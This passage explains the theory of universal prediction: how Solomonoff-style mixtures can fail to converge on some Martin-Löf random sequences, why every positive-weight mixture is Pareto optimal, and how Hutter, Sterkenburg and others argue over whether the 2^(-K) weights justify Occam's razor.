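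The mixture ξ may be a semimeasure, but μ must be a proper measure. If μ gave some probability to the sequence ending, the relative entropy d at a step could be negative. For instance, if μ gives each bit probability 1/4 and ends the sequence with probability 1/2, while ξ gives each bit 1/2, then d is about −0.35. Negative terms could cancel large positive ones, so a bound on the sum would no longer bound the errors.

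### Random sequences on which the predictions fail

One might hope that convergence fails only on sequences that μ would not plausibly produce. Per Martin-Löf made the idea of a plausible sequence precise. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out, such as having the right long-run frequencies. An equivalent condition, due to Levin, is that the universal prior never exceeds a fixed multiple of μ on the beginnings of the sequence. Such sequences have total probability 1 under μ. A textbook contained a proof that the universal predictions converge on all of them, but Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, asked whether the result was true.

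It is false for at least some universal priors. Milovanov's example of a mixture that predicts badly on a random sequence of coin flips was of this kind, and Hutter and Muchnik show how to construct one:

1. Start with any universal prior M and build a sequence α. The n-th bit is 0 if M gives the resulting string a probability of at most 2^(−n), and 1 otherwise. Since M is a semimeasure, its probability for the first n bits of α is then never more than 2^(−n). By Levin's condition, α is random for the fair coin.
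2. Read α as a binary fraction and pick a random point between 0 and 1. Let ν(x) be the probability that the point lies below α and its binary digits begin with x. A program can approximate α from below, so ν is lower semicomputable.
3. Suppose the data agree with α so far and the next bit of α is 0. Every point below α with the same beginning also continues with 0, so ν predicts the 0 with certainty.
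4. Form the new prior M′ = (8/9) · ν + (1/9) · M. It dominates everything that M dominates. Wherever α has a 0 followed by a 1, ν's probability for the data is large enough compared with M's that M′ gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3.

The pattern 01 occurs at about a quarter of the positions in α, so the predictions of M′ never converge to the correct value of 1/2.

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *On Martin-Löf convergence of Solomonoff's mixture*, prove that every universal mixture fails to converge on some Martin-Löf random sequence. The priors of universal machines are exactly the universal mixtures, so no reference machine can be preferred on the grounds that it avoids this failure. Saarinen (2025), in *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, extends some of these failure results from the fair coin to other computable measures that meet a boundedness condition.

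The failures occur only on a narrow set of sequences. Lattimore and Hutter cite a proof that every universal prior converges on sequences that are random even under tests that can use a halting oracle. They leave open whether a dominating semimeasure that is not a universal mixture could converge on all Martin-Löf random sequences.

Hutter and Muchnik prove that a mixture over a smaller class, the computable measures, converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence if the weights are suitable. They also construct a lower semicomputable semimeasure that converges on all these sequences, but it does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. They believed that the mixture over computable measures was not limit-computable, but some choices of weights make it limit-computable, as described earlier. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* suggests that the weights in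 Hutter and Muchnik's proof should also do this, though the details remain to be checked.

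## Testing a predictor for Pareto optimality

The loss bounds allow for a predictor that does better than the mixture. Giving more weight to the true source μ improves predictions under μ, but the forecaster does not know which hypothesis is μ, and more weight for one hypothesis leaves less for the others. In 2003 Hutter therefore asked whether another predictor could do better than the mixture under one hypothesis without doing worse under any other.

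If no such rival exists, the mixture is Pareto optimal, a term borrowed from economics. The definition depends on how we measure performance. Let F(ν, ρ) be the error of predictor ρ when ν generates the data, for example its expected total squared error. Then ξ is Pareto optimal for F if there is no ρ with

F(ν, ρ) ≤ F(ν, ξ) for every ν in the class, and F(ν, ρ) < F(ν, ξ) for at least one.

Hutter calls this a minimal demand, since a predictor that fails it cannot be optimal in any reasonable sense.

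### A trade-off between two coins

The two bent coins from earlier land heads with probability 1/4 and 3/4. Before the first toss, a forecaster assigns probability q to heads. The squared error is (q − 1/4)² if the first coin is being tossed and (q − 3/4)² if the second is.

| Prediction q | Error under the first coin | Error under the second coin | Weight of the second coin that gives q |
|---|---|---|---|
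| 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.0225 | 0.1225 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.3025 | 0.0025 | none |

Neither 0.4 nor 0.5 beats the other, because 0.4 is better under the first coin and worse under the second. But 0.75 beats 0.8, because it has a smaller error under both coins. In general, if q is outside the range from 1/4 to 3/4, the nearer end of the range beats it. Moving q within the range reduces the error under one coin and increases it under the other, so every q from 1/4 to 3/4 is Pareto optimal.

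A mixture that gives the second coin weight w predicts q = 1/4 + w/2. Each q strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 therefore comes from exactly one pair of positive weights. The test excludes q = 0.8 but gives no reason to prefer equal weights to weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

### Why every mixture with positive weights passes

Hutter proved that the same holds for any countable class of probability measures and for most of the usual error measures. The proof for losses is by contradiction. At each step, a forecaster who uses ξ takes the action with the lowest expected loss under ξ. Let L(ν) be this forecaster's expected total loss over n steps when ν generates the data, let L′(ν) be a rival's, and let the weights add up to 1.

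1. Suppose L′(ν) ≤ L(ν) for every hypothesis, with L′(ν) < L(ν) for at least one.
2. Multiply each loss by the weight of its hypothesis and add up. All the weights are positive, so the rival's sum is strictly smaller.
3. Since ξ is the weighted sum of the hypotheses, these two sums are the expected losses of the rival and the forecaster when ξ itself generates the data.
4. The forecaster's actions minimise the expected loss under ξ, so the rival's sum cannot be smaller. This contradicts step 2.

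Predicting the next symbol is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a wrong symbol and 0 for a correct one. The proof of Pareto optimality uses the whole sum that defines ξ, so it is the only proof here for which dominance is not enough.

For squared error there is an exact formula. Fix the data so far, and let w(ν) now stand for the current weights, after updating. Suppose that hypothesis ν gives the next symbol i the probability νᵢ, the mixture gives it zᵢ, and a rival gives it rᵢ. The rival's squared error under ν minus the mixture's is

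Σᵢ (νᵢ − rᵢ)² − Σᵢ (νᵢ − zᵢ)² = Σᵢ (rᵢ² − 2νᵢrᵢ + 2νᵢzᵢ − zᵢ²).

Now average over the hypotheses with their current weights. The average of νᵢ is zᵢ, by the definition of a mixture, so the right side becomes

Σᵢ (rᵢ² − 2zᵢrᵢ + zᵢ²) = Σᵢ (rᵢ − zᵢ)².

On average, then, the rival's error exceeds the mixture's by the squared distance between their predictions, so a rival that predicts differently must do worse under at least one hypothesis. With equal weights on the two coins, the average error is 0.0625 at q = 0.5 and 0.0725 at q = 0.4, a difference of 0.01, which is the square of 0.1.

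For relative entropy, the same averaging gives an average difference of Σᵢ zᵢ ln(zᵢ/rᵢ), which is the relative entropy between the mixture's prediction and the rival's. This is also never negative, and it is zero only if the predictions agree.

Semimeasures complicate this last case. The normalised prior M_norm always gives the next symbol a higher probability than M_U does, so its relative entropy is lower under every hypothesis, and M_U fails the test. M_U passes if we count the end of the sequence as an additional symbol, because M_norm gives that symbol probability zero and therefore has infinite relative entropy under any hypothesis under which the sequence might end.

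### Absolute distance

Hutter notes that the theorem fails if we measure error by the absolute difference between two probabilities instead of its square. The two coins give a counterexample on the second toss.

With equal starting weights, the mixture predicts 1/2 on the first toss, then 0.625 after a 1 and 0.375 after a 0. Let a rival also predict 1/2 on the first toss but then jump to 0.75 after a 1 and to 0.25 after a 0. Suppose the second coin is the real one. The first toss is a 1 with probability 0.75, so the expected absolute errors on the second toss are

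- 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.375 = 0.1875 for the mixture
- 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for the rival.

By symmetry, the errors are the same if the first coin is real. The rival is therefore better under both hypotheses, so the mixture is not Pareto optimal.

This is because a weighted average of squared distances is smallest at the mean, which is what a mixture predicts, while a weighted average of absolute distances is smallest at the median. After a 1, the second coin has three quarters of the weight, so the median is that coin's probability, 0.75. Squared error gives more weight to the rival's occasional large mistakes, and the rival's error of 0.0625 on the second toss is worse than the mixture's 0.047.

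This failure concerns the distance between two probabilities. The proof for losses still covers the absolute loss from the last section, which depends on the bit that actually comes up. Hutter considers the exception harmless because anyone who has to act on a prediction cares about the resulting losses, and the theorem always holds for those.

### What "uniquely Pareto-optimal" means

Hutter describes ξ as "uniquely Pareto-optimal" for squared error and relative entropy. His proof shows that, for fixed weights, which determine ξ, no different predictor does at least as well as ξ under every hypothesis. Even a tie under every hypothesis is impossible, because the average difference is zero only if the two predictors agree. The proof doesn't show that only one predictor is Pareto-optimal.

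In the coin example, q = 0.5 and q = 0.4 are each uniquely Pareto optimal in this sense, because any other prediction makes at least one of the two errors larger. Hutter writes, in discussing the choice of weights, that every mixture with positive weights is Pareto optimal.

Different mixtures can have the same loss, because a forecaster's loss depends only on the actions taken. In the umbrella example, forecasters who put the probability of rain at 0.3 and at 0.6 both carry an umbrella, so they have the same loss. The action is still unique, provided there is a fixed rule for breaking ties.

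### Which predictors fail

The test is stricter over several tosses than the table suggests. A forecaster who predicts 1/2 on every toss of the two bent coins passes on each toss taken alone, because 1/2 lies between 1/4 and 3/4. But over two tosses this forecaster's expected total squared error is 0.125 under either coin, while the mixture with equal weights has a total of only about 0.109 under either coin, so the forecaster fails. To pass, a forecaster's predictions on different tosses must be consistent with a single set of weights.

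With a fair coin added to the class, the same forecaster is Pareto optimal. It predicts 1/2 every time, so its error is zero if the fair coin generates the data. Another predictor can match that only by making the same predictions, so no different predictor can do at least as well under all three coins.

This matters for universal priors because their class contains every computable measure. If a computable measure gives every string a positive probability and is used as a predictor, its squared error and relative entropy are zero when the true source is that same measure. Any other predictor that does as well in that case must make identical predictions, so every such measure is Pareto optimal over the universal class. This includes the uniform measure, whose predictions never change with the data, and a measure that gives each bit a 99% chance of being a 1, even after a million 0s.

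Enlarging the class makes Pareto optimality easier to achieve. For the universal class, the test excludes few of the predictors anyone would want to exclude. The convergence theorem, rather than Pareto optimality, distinguishes a universal mixture from the uniform measure. Leike and Hutter later found that the test is even weaker for agents.

### Balanced Pareto optimality

The test also allows bad bargains. Suppose a rival does very slightly worse than the mixture under one hypothesis and far better under a thousand others. The rival does not count against the mixture's Pareto optimality, though most people would prefer it. Hutter therefore considers a stronger property, which allows a gain under some hypotheses to make up for a loss under others. A mixture is balanced Pareto optimal if, for every rival,

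Σ w(ν) · [L′(ν) − L(ν)] ≥ 0.

No rival has a lower average loss when the hypotheses are weighted by w. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* has the corresponding theorem for agents that collect rewards.

The inequality limits how much a rival can improve under one hypothesis by doing worse under another. If its loss is higher only under hypothesis λ, by an amount a, then its loss under another hypothesis η can be lower by at most a · w(λ)/w(η). Suppose η is simple and has weight 2^(−10), while λ is complicated and has weight 2^(−30). A rival with one more unit of loss under λ can reduce its loss under η by at most about a millionth of a unit, whereas a rival with one more unit of loss under η could reduce its loss under λ by up to about a million units.

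Hutter thinks this is a good trade. He argues that most environments are completely random and of no interest, so performing slightly worse in each of them allows excellent performance in the few that have some structure. But this is an argument for particular weights, and balanced Pareto optimality does not justify that choice, because it defines which trades are fair only after the weights are chosen.

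The coins show the circularity. With equal weights, the average squared error is 0.0625 at q = 0.5 and 0.0725 at q = 0.4, so 0.5 is better. With weights of 0.7 on the first coin and 0.3 on the second, the averages are 0.0625 and 0.0525, so 0.4 is better. Each mixture must be best under its own weights, because the weighted average of the losses is the expected loss under ξ, which a forecaster using ξ minimises. Two people who disagree about the weights can each show that their own mixture is balanced Pareto optimal, so this result gives neither of them a reason to switch.

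Some weights do not identify a single best predictor. For example, if the 2^n deterministic sequences from the last section are weighted equally, every predictor makes n/2 mistakes on average in the first n predictions, so all of them are balanced Pareto optimal. Hutter interprets the "no free lunch" theorems about search and optimisation in the same way, as cases where every algorithm meets the criterion.

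### Is every Pareto-optimal predictor a mixture?

If only mixtures could pass the test, every Pareto-optimal predictor would be Bayesian for some choice of weights. Statisticians studied this question long before Hutter, in a more general setting. They call a procedure admissible if it is Pareto optimal, and Bayes if it minimises the average expected loss for some choice of weights. Abraham Wald proved the classic results. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) showed that, under certain conditions, the Bayes procedures form an essentially complete class, meaning that for any other procedure there is a Bayes procedure whose expected loss is at least as low in every possible state of the world. *Characterization of the Minimal Complete Class of Decision Functions* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) studied the case of finitely many distributions and decisions.

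Duanmu and Roy (2016) explain in *On Extended Admissible Procedures and their Nonstandard Bayes Risk* that, with finitely many hypotheses and finite losses, every admissible procedure is Bayes, and every Bayes procedure that gives every hypothesis positive weight is admissible. A Bayes procedure that gives some hypothesis zero weight can be inadmissible. If all the weight is on the hypothesis that every symbol is a 1, for example, Bayes' rule does not determine what to predict after a 0, and a bad prediction there would not affect the weighted average loss.

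The proof that admissible procedures are Bayes is geometric, and the coins illustrate it. We can plot each prediction as a point whose coordinates are its errors under the first and second coins. The Pareto-optimal predictions form a curve that bulges towards the origin. Through any point on this curve we can draw a line with no achievable point on the side nearer the origin. The slope of this line gives the weights. Near q = 0.4, reducing the error under the first coin by 3 small units raises the error under the second by 7. These changes cancel if the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, since 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 × 7, and those are the weights of the mixture that predicts 0.4.

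Universal priors need infinitely many hypotheses, and for that case Hutter left open in 2003 under which conditions every Pareto-optimal strategy can be based on a Bayes mixture. Some condition is necessary, as another set of coins shows. Let the k-th coin land heads with probability 1/2 + 1/k, for k = 3, 4, 5, and so on. Every coin favours heads, so any mixture gives heads a probability above 1/2 on the first toss. Yet the prediction 1/2 is Pareto optimal. Predicting 0.51 is worse under the coin with k = 1000, which lands heads with probability 0.501, and any other prediction above 1/2 is likewise worse under coins that are close enough to fair. A prediction below 1/2 is worse under every coin.

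Always predicting 1/2 remains Pareto optimal over any fixed number of tosses, although no choice of weights produces it. We can only approach it by moving the weight ever further along the list. If we add the fair coin to the class, putting all the weight on that coin produces this prediction.

The same thing happens in ordinary statistics. Duanmu and Roy cite the problem of estimating the mean of a bell curve from a sample, where the sample mean is admissible but not Bayes. It is a limit of Bayes estimates whose priors spread more and more evenly over the number line, but no probability distribution is perfectly even over the whole line. Equal weights fail on an infinite list for much the same reason. Wald and his successors recovered the correspondence by adding conditions. Typically, the set of hypotheses must be compact, so that it includes limits like the fair coin, and the expected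 loss must vary continuously from one hypothesis to the next.

Duanmu and Roy instead also allow weights that are infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. A procedure is extended admissible, a weaker property than admissibility, if no rival beats it by at least some fixed margin under every hypothesis. They prove that a procedure with finite expected losses is extended admissible exactly when, for some prior that may use such weights, its average loss is within an infinitesimal of the lowest possible. This result preserves the link between admissibility and Bayesian optimality, but only by using weights that no ordinary mixture can have.

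### Matching any predictor with a mixture

For sequence prediction, a strong result holds without such conditions if we ask for less than an exact match. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, measured performance by the long-run average relative entropy per symbol and allowed the class of hypotheses to be any set of measures, even an uncountable one. Ryabko proved that for every predictor ρ, some mixture of countably many members of the class has a long-run average no higher than ρ's under every hypothesis in the class, so mixtures are always essentially complete by this measure.

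A long-run average can be low even if the early predictions are terrible, so Ryabko (2018), in *Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors*, bounded the total after n symbols. The mixture's total exceeds ρ's by at most 8 log₂ n bits, plus a smaller term that grows like log log n. After a million symbols, the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per symbol. Some excess is unavoidable, because for some classes no mixture stays within a fixed number of bits of a certain predictor under every hypothesis.

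The weights in this theorem depend on the predictor ρ. For each n, the proof selects hypotheses one after another to cover the strings of length n, starting with those that cover the most probability under ρ, and gives the k-th one a weight proportional to 1/(k log² k). One must therefore already have a good predictor to find the mixture that matches it. Ryabko writes that a general method for finding the best prior is perhaps the most important step still missing.

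Measuring loss by its long-run average also changes which predictors are Pareto optimal. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) considers classes, such as the class of all deterministic sequences, that are so large that every predictor has a positive average loss under some hypothesis. Over such a class, no predictor is Pareto optimal. Suppose a predictor ρ has a positive average loss under a hypothesis μ. The equal mixture of ρ and μ has a total loss of at most one bit under μ, so its average loss tends to zero. Under every other hypothesis, its total loss exceeds that of ρ by at most one bit, which does not change the long-run average. The mixture therefore beats ρ, and it can be beaten in the same way. This argument fails for total loss over finitely many symbols, because the extra bit then counts.

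All predictors whose long-run average loss is zero under every hypothesis are Pareto optimal and tied. Every mixture with positive weights over the computable measures is one of these predictors, because the bound on its total loss does not grow with the number of symbols.

All these results assume that the true source belongs to the class. *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors* (Ryabko, 2019) drops this assumption and treats the members of the class as experts to compete with on arbitrary data. In this setting, there is a class for which some predictor does as well as the best expert in the long run, but every mixture of the experts falls behind by an amount proportional to the number of symbols. This can happen only if the class is uncountable. Over a countable class, as Sterkenburg emphasises, the bound on a mixture's additional logarithmic loss holds on every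 sequence. Ryabko advises choosing a class large enough to contain the source, even if accurate prediction then becomes impossible.

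## Setting the weights by Occam's razor

Every mixture with positive weights is Pareto optimal, so Pareto optimality gives no basis for choosing the weights. The convergence and loss bounds, however, depend on the true source's weight w through ln(1/w), so a larger weight gives a better bound. Call −log₂ w(ν) the code length of hypothesis ν in bits. Each extra bit adds ln 2 to ln(1/w). A forecaster who doesn't know the true source would like every hypothesis to have a large weight, but the weights can add up to at most 1.

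No choice of weights is best for every hypothesis. Given any weights on an infinite list, we can pick a hypothesis whose penalty, log2(1/weight), is at least a million bits, then halve all the weights and give the freed 1/2 to that hypothesis. Its penalty falls to at most 1 bit, while every other hypothesis's penalty rises by only 1 bit. Weights can therefore be best only up to a constant and among alternatives of a certain kind, and Hutter argues for the weights 2^(−K(ν)) in this sense.

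### From the maxim to a rate

In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) puts "derive" in quotation marks when he announces the universal weights. The weights meet the conditions he takes from Epicurus and Occam, and they sum to at most 1.

Other functions of K do so too, so the rate of decrease needs its own argument. Weights of the form 2^(−a·K(ν)), with a fixed and less than 1, fall too slowly, and their sum is infinite. If we identify each hypothesis with its number on the list, a number with n binary digits has complexity at most n + 2 log₂ n + c, where c is a constant. With a = 1/2 and n = 1000, each such number has a weight of at least 2^(−510 − c/2). There are 2^999 of these numbers, so their total weight is at least 2^(489 − c/2). This lower bound grows without limit as n increases, because c stays fixed.

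If a is greater than 1, the sum is finite but every penalty is a times as large. With a = 2, a source of complexity 100 has a penalty of 200 bits, and the limit on its expected total squared error rises from about 34.7 to 69.3. So among weights of this form with a finite sum, those with a = 1 decrease most slowly and give the best bounds.

At this rate, each additional bit in a hypothesis's program halves its weight. The hypothesis makes up for an extra bit if it predicts with certainty one more symbol that a rival treats as a coin toss. Suppose the data are 1,000 random bits and a hypothesis predicts exactly those bits. It gives the data probability 1, while the fair coin gives them 2^(−1000). But its program has to contain the data, which takes about 1,000 bits, so the two hypotheses end up with roughly equal weight. If the data instead had a regularity that let a 600-bit program reproduce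 them, that program would outweigh the coin by a factor of about 2^400. With a = 2, the same program would have a prior weight of 2^(−1200) and end up below the coin.

Hutter uses the universal weights to answer a standard puzzle about old evidence, which is how a Bayesian should treat a theory proposed after the data are known. For example, astronomers knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit well before Einstein proposed general relativity. The universal weight of a theory does not depend on when someone thinks of it, and building the data into a theory lengthens its description, which lowers its weight.

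### Hutter's theorem

The more general result is Theorem 7 in Hutter's 2003 paper. It compares the universal weights with any rival weight function v that meets three conditions: its weights sum to at most 1, a program can approximate them from below, and that program is short. The universal weights then give the smallest bounds for every source, up to an additive constant in ln(1/w). Everything rests on one inequality:

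K(ν) ≤ −log₂ v(ν) + K(v) + c, for every hypothesis ν.

The left side is the cost of ν under the universal weights, and −log₂ v(ν) is its cost under the rival. K(v) is the length of the shortest program for the rival weight function, and c depends only on the reference machine. Hutter takes the inequality from a textbook by Li and Vitányi. One can prove it by turning the rival's weights into a code:

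1. Run the shortest program for v, which gives better and better lower approximations to the weight v(i) of each hypothesis i.
2. Whenever the approximation to v(i) rises past a new power of 1/2, find the largest power 2^(−k) below it and reserve a code word of length k + 1 for i.
3. The code words reserved for i all have different lengths, so the sum of 2^(−length) over them is less than v(i). Over all hypotheses the sum is therefore at most 1, so the Kraft–Chaitin theorem applies and a program can find suitable code words.
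4. The largest power of 1/2 below v(i) is at least v(i)/2, so the shortest code word for i has at most −log₂ v(i) + 2 bits.
5. The reference machine can now produce i from fixed instructions for the steps above, followed by the shortest program for v and the shortest code word for i. The length of this program is at most −log₂ v(i) + K(v) + c, and K(i) cannot be larger.

Switching from v to the universal weights therefore raises log₂(1/w) by at most K(v) + c bits, whichever hypothesis is true. All the bounds increase with ln(1/w), so this proves the theorem. The universal weights are among the weight functions compared, because a short program can approximate K from above and hence 2^(−K) from below.

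We can also write the inequality as 2^(−K(ν)) ≥ 2^(−K(v) − c) · v(ν). This is dominance again, but between weight functions rather than probabilities of data.

The constant adds to ln(1/w), but it does not simply add to every bound. If a source has a description length of 100 bits and an informed forecaster loses 2,500 in 10,000 predictions, Hutter's bound on the excess loss is 905. Another 30 bits of description length would raise that bound to about 1,044.

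Hutter adds that no predictor can do much better for most sources. There are 2^n deterministic sequences that consist of n arbitrary bits followed by 0s. Across these sequences, every predictor averages n/2 mistakes on the first n bits. Most of the sequences have a complexity of roughly n, so a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is often unavoidable.

### A rival that counts down the list

The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on from the first section follow the rule v(i) = 1/(i(i + 1)) and add up to exactly 1. This rule gives hypothesis number 2^20 a weight of about 2^(−40), which corresponds to a code length of about 40 bits. Its universal weight is much larger because a short program can compute 2^20.

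We need a particular code to calculate program lengths. Suppose the reference machine has two 10-bit instructions, one for "the following number" and one for "2 to the power of the following number". A standard self-delimiting code writes 20 as four 0s followed by its binary digits 10100, which takes 9 bits. The program for 2^20 then has 19 bits. The table gives some other program lengths, using a slightly more efficient code for the large numbers.

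| Number of the hypothesis | Cost under 1/(i(i + 1)), in bits | Cost under universal weights, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | at most 11 |
| 2^20 | 40 | at most 19 |
| A patternless number just above 2^20 | 40 | at most 39 |
| 2^1000 | 2,000 | at most 29 |
| A patternless number just above 2^1000 | 2,000 | at most 1,029 |

The universal weights can lose a few bits to the rival's weights on the hypotheses at the top of the list. The theorem limits this loss for every hypothesis, because a short program computes the rival's weights. The gain from using the universal weights can be arbitrarily large. For hypothesis 2^20, the bound on the total squared error falls from about 13.9 with the rival's weights to 6.6 with the universal weights, and for hypothesis 2^1000 it falls from about 693 to 10.

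According to Hutter, most of the universal weights are close to the reciprocal of the hypothesis's position on the list, give or take a logarithmic factor, because most position numbers have no pattern that would shorten their description. The statisticians Harold Jeffreys and Jorma Rissanen had recommended much the same rule. A simple formula can therefore approximate the universal weights except at positions with unusually short descriptions.

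After n 1s in a row, the universal prior gives a 0 a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, because the hypothesis "n 1s, then a 0" takes about K(n) bits to describe. A forecaster who has seen the sun rise every day should therefore think it more likely to fail to rise on day 2^20 than on a day of similar size whose number has no pattern. Hutter admits that this looks odd, but finds it not completely absurd. Programmers expected software to fail on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early embryo goes up in powers of two. The probabilities of failure have a finite sum over all days, so few of them can be large.

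### A rival with a favourite

The second rival is much harder to dismiss. Let λ be a hypothesis of complexity 1000. The rival gives half of its weight to λ and divides the other half in proportion to the universal weights:

v(ν) = ½ · 2^(−K(ν)), plus a further ½ if ν = λ.

The penalty for λ is at most 1 bit under this rule and 1,000 bits under the universal weights. If λ is true and deterministic, the limit on the number of mistakes is therefore no more than 1 with the rival weights and 1,000 with the universal weights. For every other hypothesis, the rival weights increase the penalty by only 1 bit, so a forecaster who compared only the bounds would have a good reason to prefer them.

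Only the short-program condition rules this rival out. Anyone with a program for v can find λ by approximating all the weights from below until one exceeds 1/2. No other weight can exceed 1/2, because the weights sum to at most 1. Adding a few instructions to a program for v therefore gives a program for λ, so K(v) must be at least 1,000 minus a constant. The inequality still holds for this rival, but it allows a loss of about 1,000 bits.

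Hutter writes the condition as K(v) = O(1), which normally means "bounded by a constant". Any single weight function that a program can approximate has some finite K(v), so the condition excludes none of them unless the constant is specified. In 2007 Hutter calls 100 a reasonable size for such a constant and 2^30 perhaps reasonable, but not 2^500. A cutoff of 100 excludes the rival, while a cutoff of 2^30 admits it and treats the 999 bits as a tolerable constant. The effect of a cutoff also depends on the reference machine, because another machine may describe λ, and hence v, in a few bits.

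The theorem therefore formalizes Occam's razor but does not prove it. If we consider only simple ways of assigning weights, the best one gives the most weight to simple hypotheses.

### "Bootstrap argument"

In the 2003 paper, Hutter first remarks that one may interpret the theorem as a justification of Occam's razor, then calls it more of a "bootstrap argument". The argument already assumes the razor twice, by restricting the hypotheses to those a program can approximate and the weight functions to those with short programs. He therefore claims only that, given those restrictions, the weights 2^(−K(ν)) are optimal.

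Hutter points out that the universal weights 2^(−K(ν)) are not the only choice that gives such good bounds, even up to a constant factor. His example uses the fact that the universal mixture ξ is itself one of the lower semicomputable semimeasures. Suppose another prior puts weight 1/2 on ξ, as a single hypothesis, and arbitrarily little on all the others. A simple hypothesis ν may then have a weight of only 2^(−1,000,000), which on its own suggests a very poor bound. But the new mixture contains half of ξ, and ξ contains ν with weight 2^(−K(ν)). The new mixture is therefore at least ½ · 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x) on every string x, so its true bound is at most 1 bit worse than that of the universal weights.

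So the theorem compares the bounds derived from the weights, which may be far from the best bounds that hold for the mixture. Hutter notes that, formally, all positive weights lead to the same universal distribution within a multiplicative constant, but that the constant may not be acceptably small. The argument for universal weights is only about the size of that constant.

### The circularity objection

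Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, examines a broader argument that he finds suggested in many writings on the subject. The first premise is that Solomonoff's predictors have a distinctive preference for simplicity, since they give higher probability to data with shorter descriptions. The second is that they are reliable, because their predictions converge to the true probabilities. The conclusion is that predictors with a preference for simplicity are reliable, which would justify Occam's razor as a guide to the truth.

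Sterkenburg's objection starts from the representation theorem, by which Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayes mixtures over lower semicomputable hypotheses. Anyone who uses a Bayes mixture assumes that the source is among its hypotheses, and the mixture converges if this is true. For example, a forecaster who mixes the two bent coins from the beginning will learn which coin is in play, provided it is one of the two, but this is no evidence that those coins are more likely to be in play than others. Anyone who uses Solomonoff's predictors assumes that the source is lower semicomputable, which Sterkenburg calls effectiveness. The argument therefore shows only that predictors based on the assumption of effectiveness are reliable if effectiveness holds, which gives no independent support to a preference for simplicity.

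In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg adds that it is unclear what simplicity contributes at all. The proof of convergence uses dominance, which does not depend on how we represent the prior. We can also replace the coin flips with another source of input without changing the class of priors, and then a description's length no longer determines its probability. The rival weights above support his point too, since 1/(i(i + 1)), 2^(−2K(ν)) and the weights with a favourite of complexity 1000 all give mixtures that converge under every computable source.

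A weak form of the razor holds trivially for every mixture, in that all the weights must be small beyond some level of complexity. The weights cannot sum to more than 1, so fewer than 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight above 1/1000, and a similar limit applies to any other threshold. The same argument works if we order the hypotheses alphabetically instead of by complexity. Sterkenburg makes a related observation about predictors. Any probability distribution corresponds to some way of measuring description length, with shorter descriptions for more probable data, so every predictor favours simplicity of some kind. In *Universal prediction*, Sterkenburg (2018) goes further and argues that defining simplicity as compressibility is problematic.

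The objection is convincing against the argument from convergence. Theorem 7, however, concerns the number of errors made before convergence, which does depend on the weights. A forecaster with universal weights makes at most 20 mistakes on a deterministic sequence of complexity 20, while one who gives that sequence a weight of 2^(−1000) may make 1,000. The universal weights are thus a good choice if the sources we meet tend to have short programs on our reference machine, which is an empirical matter that neither theorem establishes.

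### Common sense and free lunches

Proponents of universal weights reply that some such assumption is unavoidable and that this one is very mild. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) describe a preference for simple explanations as common sense. If your watch shows one o'clock, it may be one o'clock, or it may be three o'clock and the watch two hours slow, or a friend may have changed the watch as a joke. All these hypotheses fit what you see, but you couldn't use the watch to tell the time if you gave them equal credence.

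Rathmanner and Hutter make the same reply to the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which all learning algorithms perform equally badly when averaged over all possible data sets. The average treats every data set as equally likely, so after a long run of black ravens, a white raven would be as probable as another black one. They find this assumption absurd for any real situation and think it is enough to assume that the world has some structure, without specifying which.

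Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that it is circular to argue that induction will work because it has worked before, and they do not claim to escape Hume's problem. They claim only that one can prove that learning works if one assumes Occam's razor and a general bias towards structured environments. On this point they are closer to Sterkenburg than the papers' titles suggest, since he also holds that every learning method needs an inductive assumption. He disagrees with them about whether one assumption can serve for all problems. They call the universal weights "completely objective", although their treatise leaves the choice of reference machine unresolved.

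Common sense also doesn't settle the rate. The watch example supports giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, and the weights 2^(−2K(ν)) do that too.

### Confirmation and invariance

In the 2007 paper, Hutter defends the universal weights by showing which problems they avoid. The first problem concerns general laws. Suppose an unknown share θ of all ravens is black, and we initially consider every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After we see n ravens, all black, Laplace's rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + k + 1) that the next k are black too. If there are a million ravens and we have seen 1,000, all black, the probability that the rest are black is only about 0.001. For an infinite population it is zero, however many black ravens we see, because the single value θ = 1 started with probability zero.

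If we instead put half of our initial belief on θ = 1, the law that all ravens are black has a probability of 1001/1002 after we observe 1,000 black ravens. The universal weights share this advantage because they give every computable value of θ, including 1, a positive weight. Any other choice of positive weights would do the same, so the advantage comes from Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis consistent with the data rather than from Occam's razor.

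The second problem is that the probabilities given by the principle of indifference depend on how we describe the possibilities. If all values of θ are equally likely, θ is below 1/4 with probability 1/4, but if all values of √θ are equally likely, that probability is 1/2. The result also depends on how we group the possibilities. Suppose we record ravens as black, white or coloured and treat all combinations of the three shares as equally likely. The probability that more than half of all ravens are black is then 1/4, but it would be 1/2 if we had recorded only black and non-black.

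The universal weights change little when the hypotheses are redescribed or grouped. If a short program f converts one description of the hypotheses into another and back, K changes by at most a constant, so each weight changes by at most a constant factor. Hutter proves that when f merges several hypotheses into one, the sum of their universal weights equals the universal weight of the merged hypothesis, up to a constant factor.

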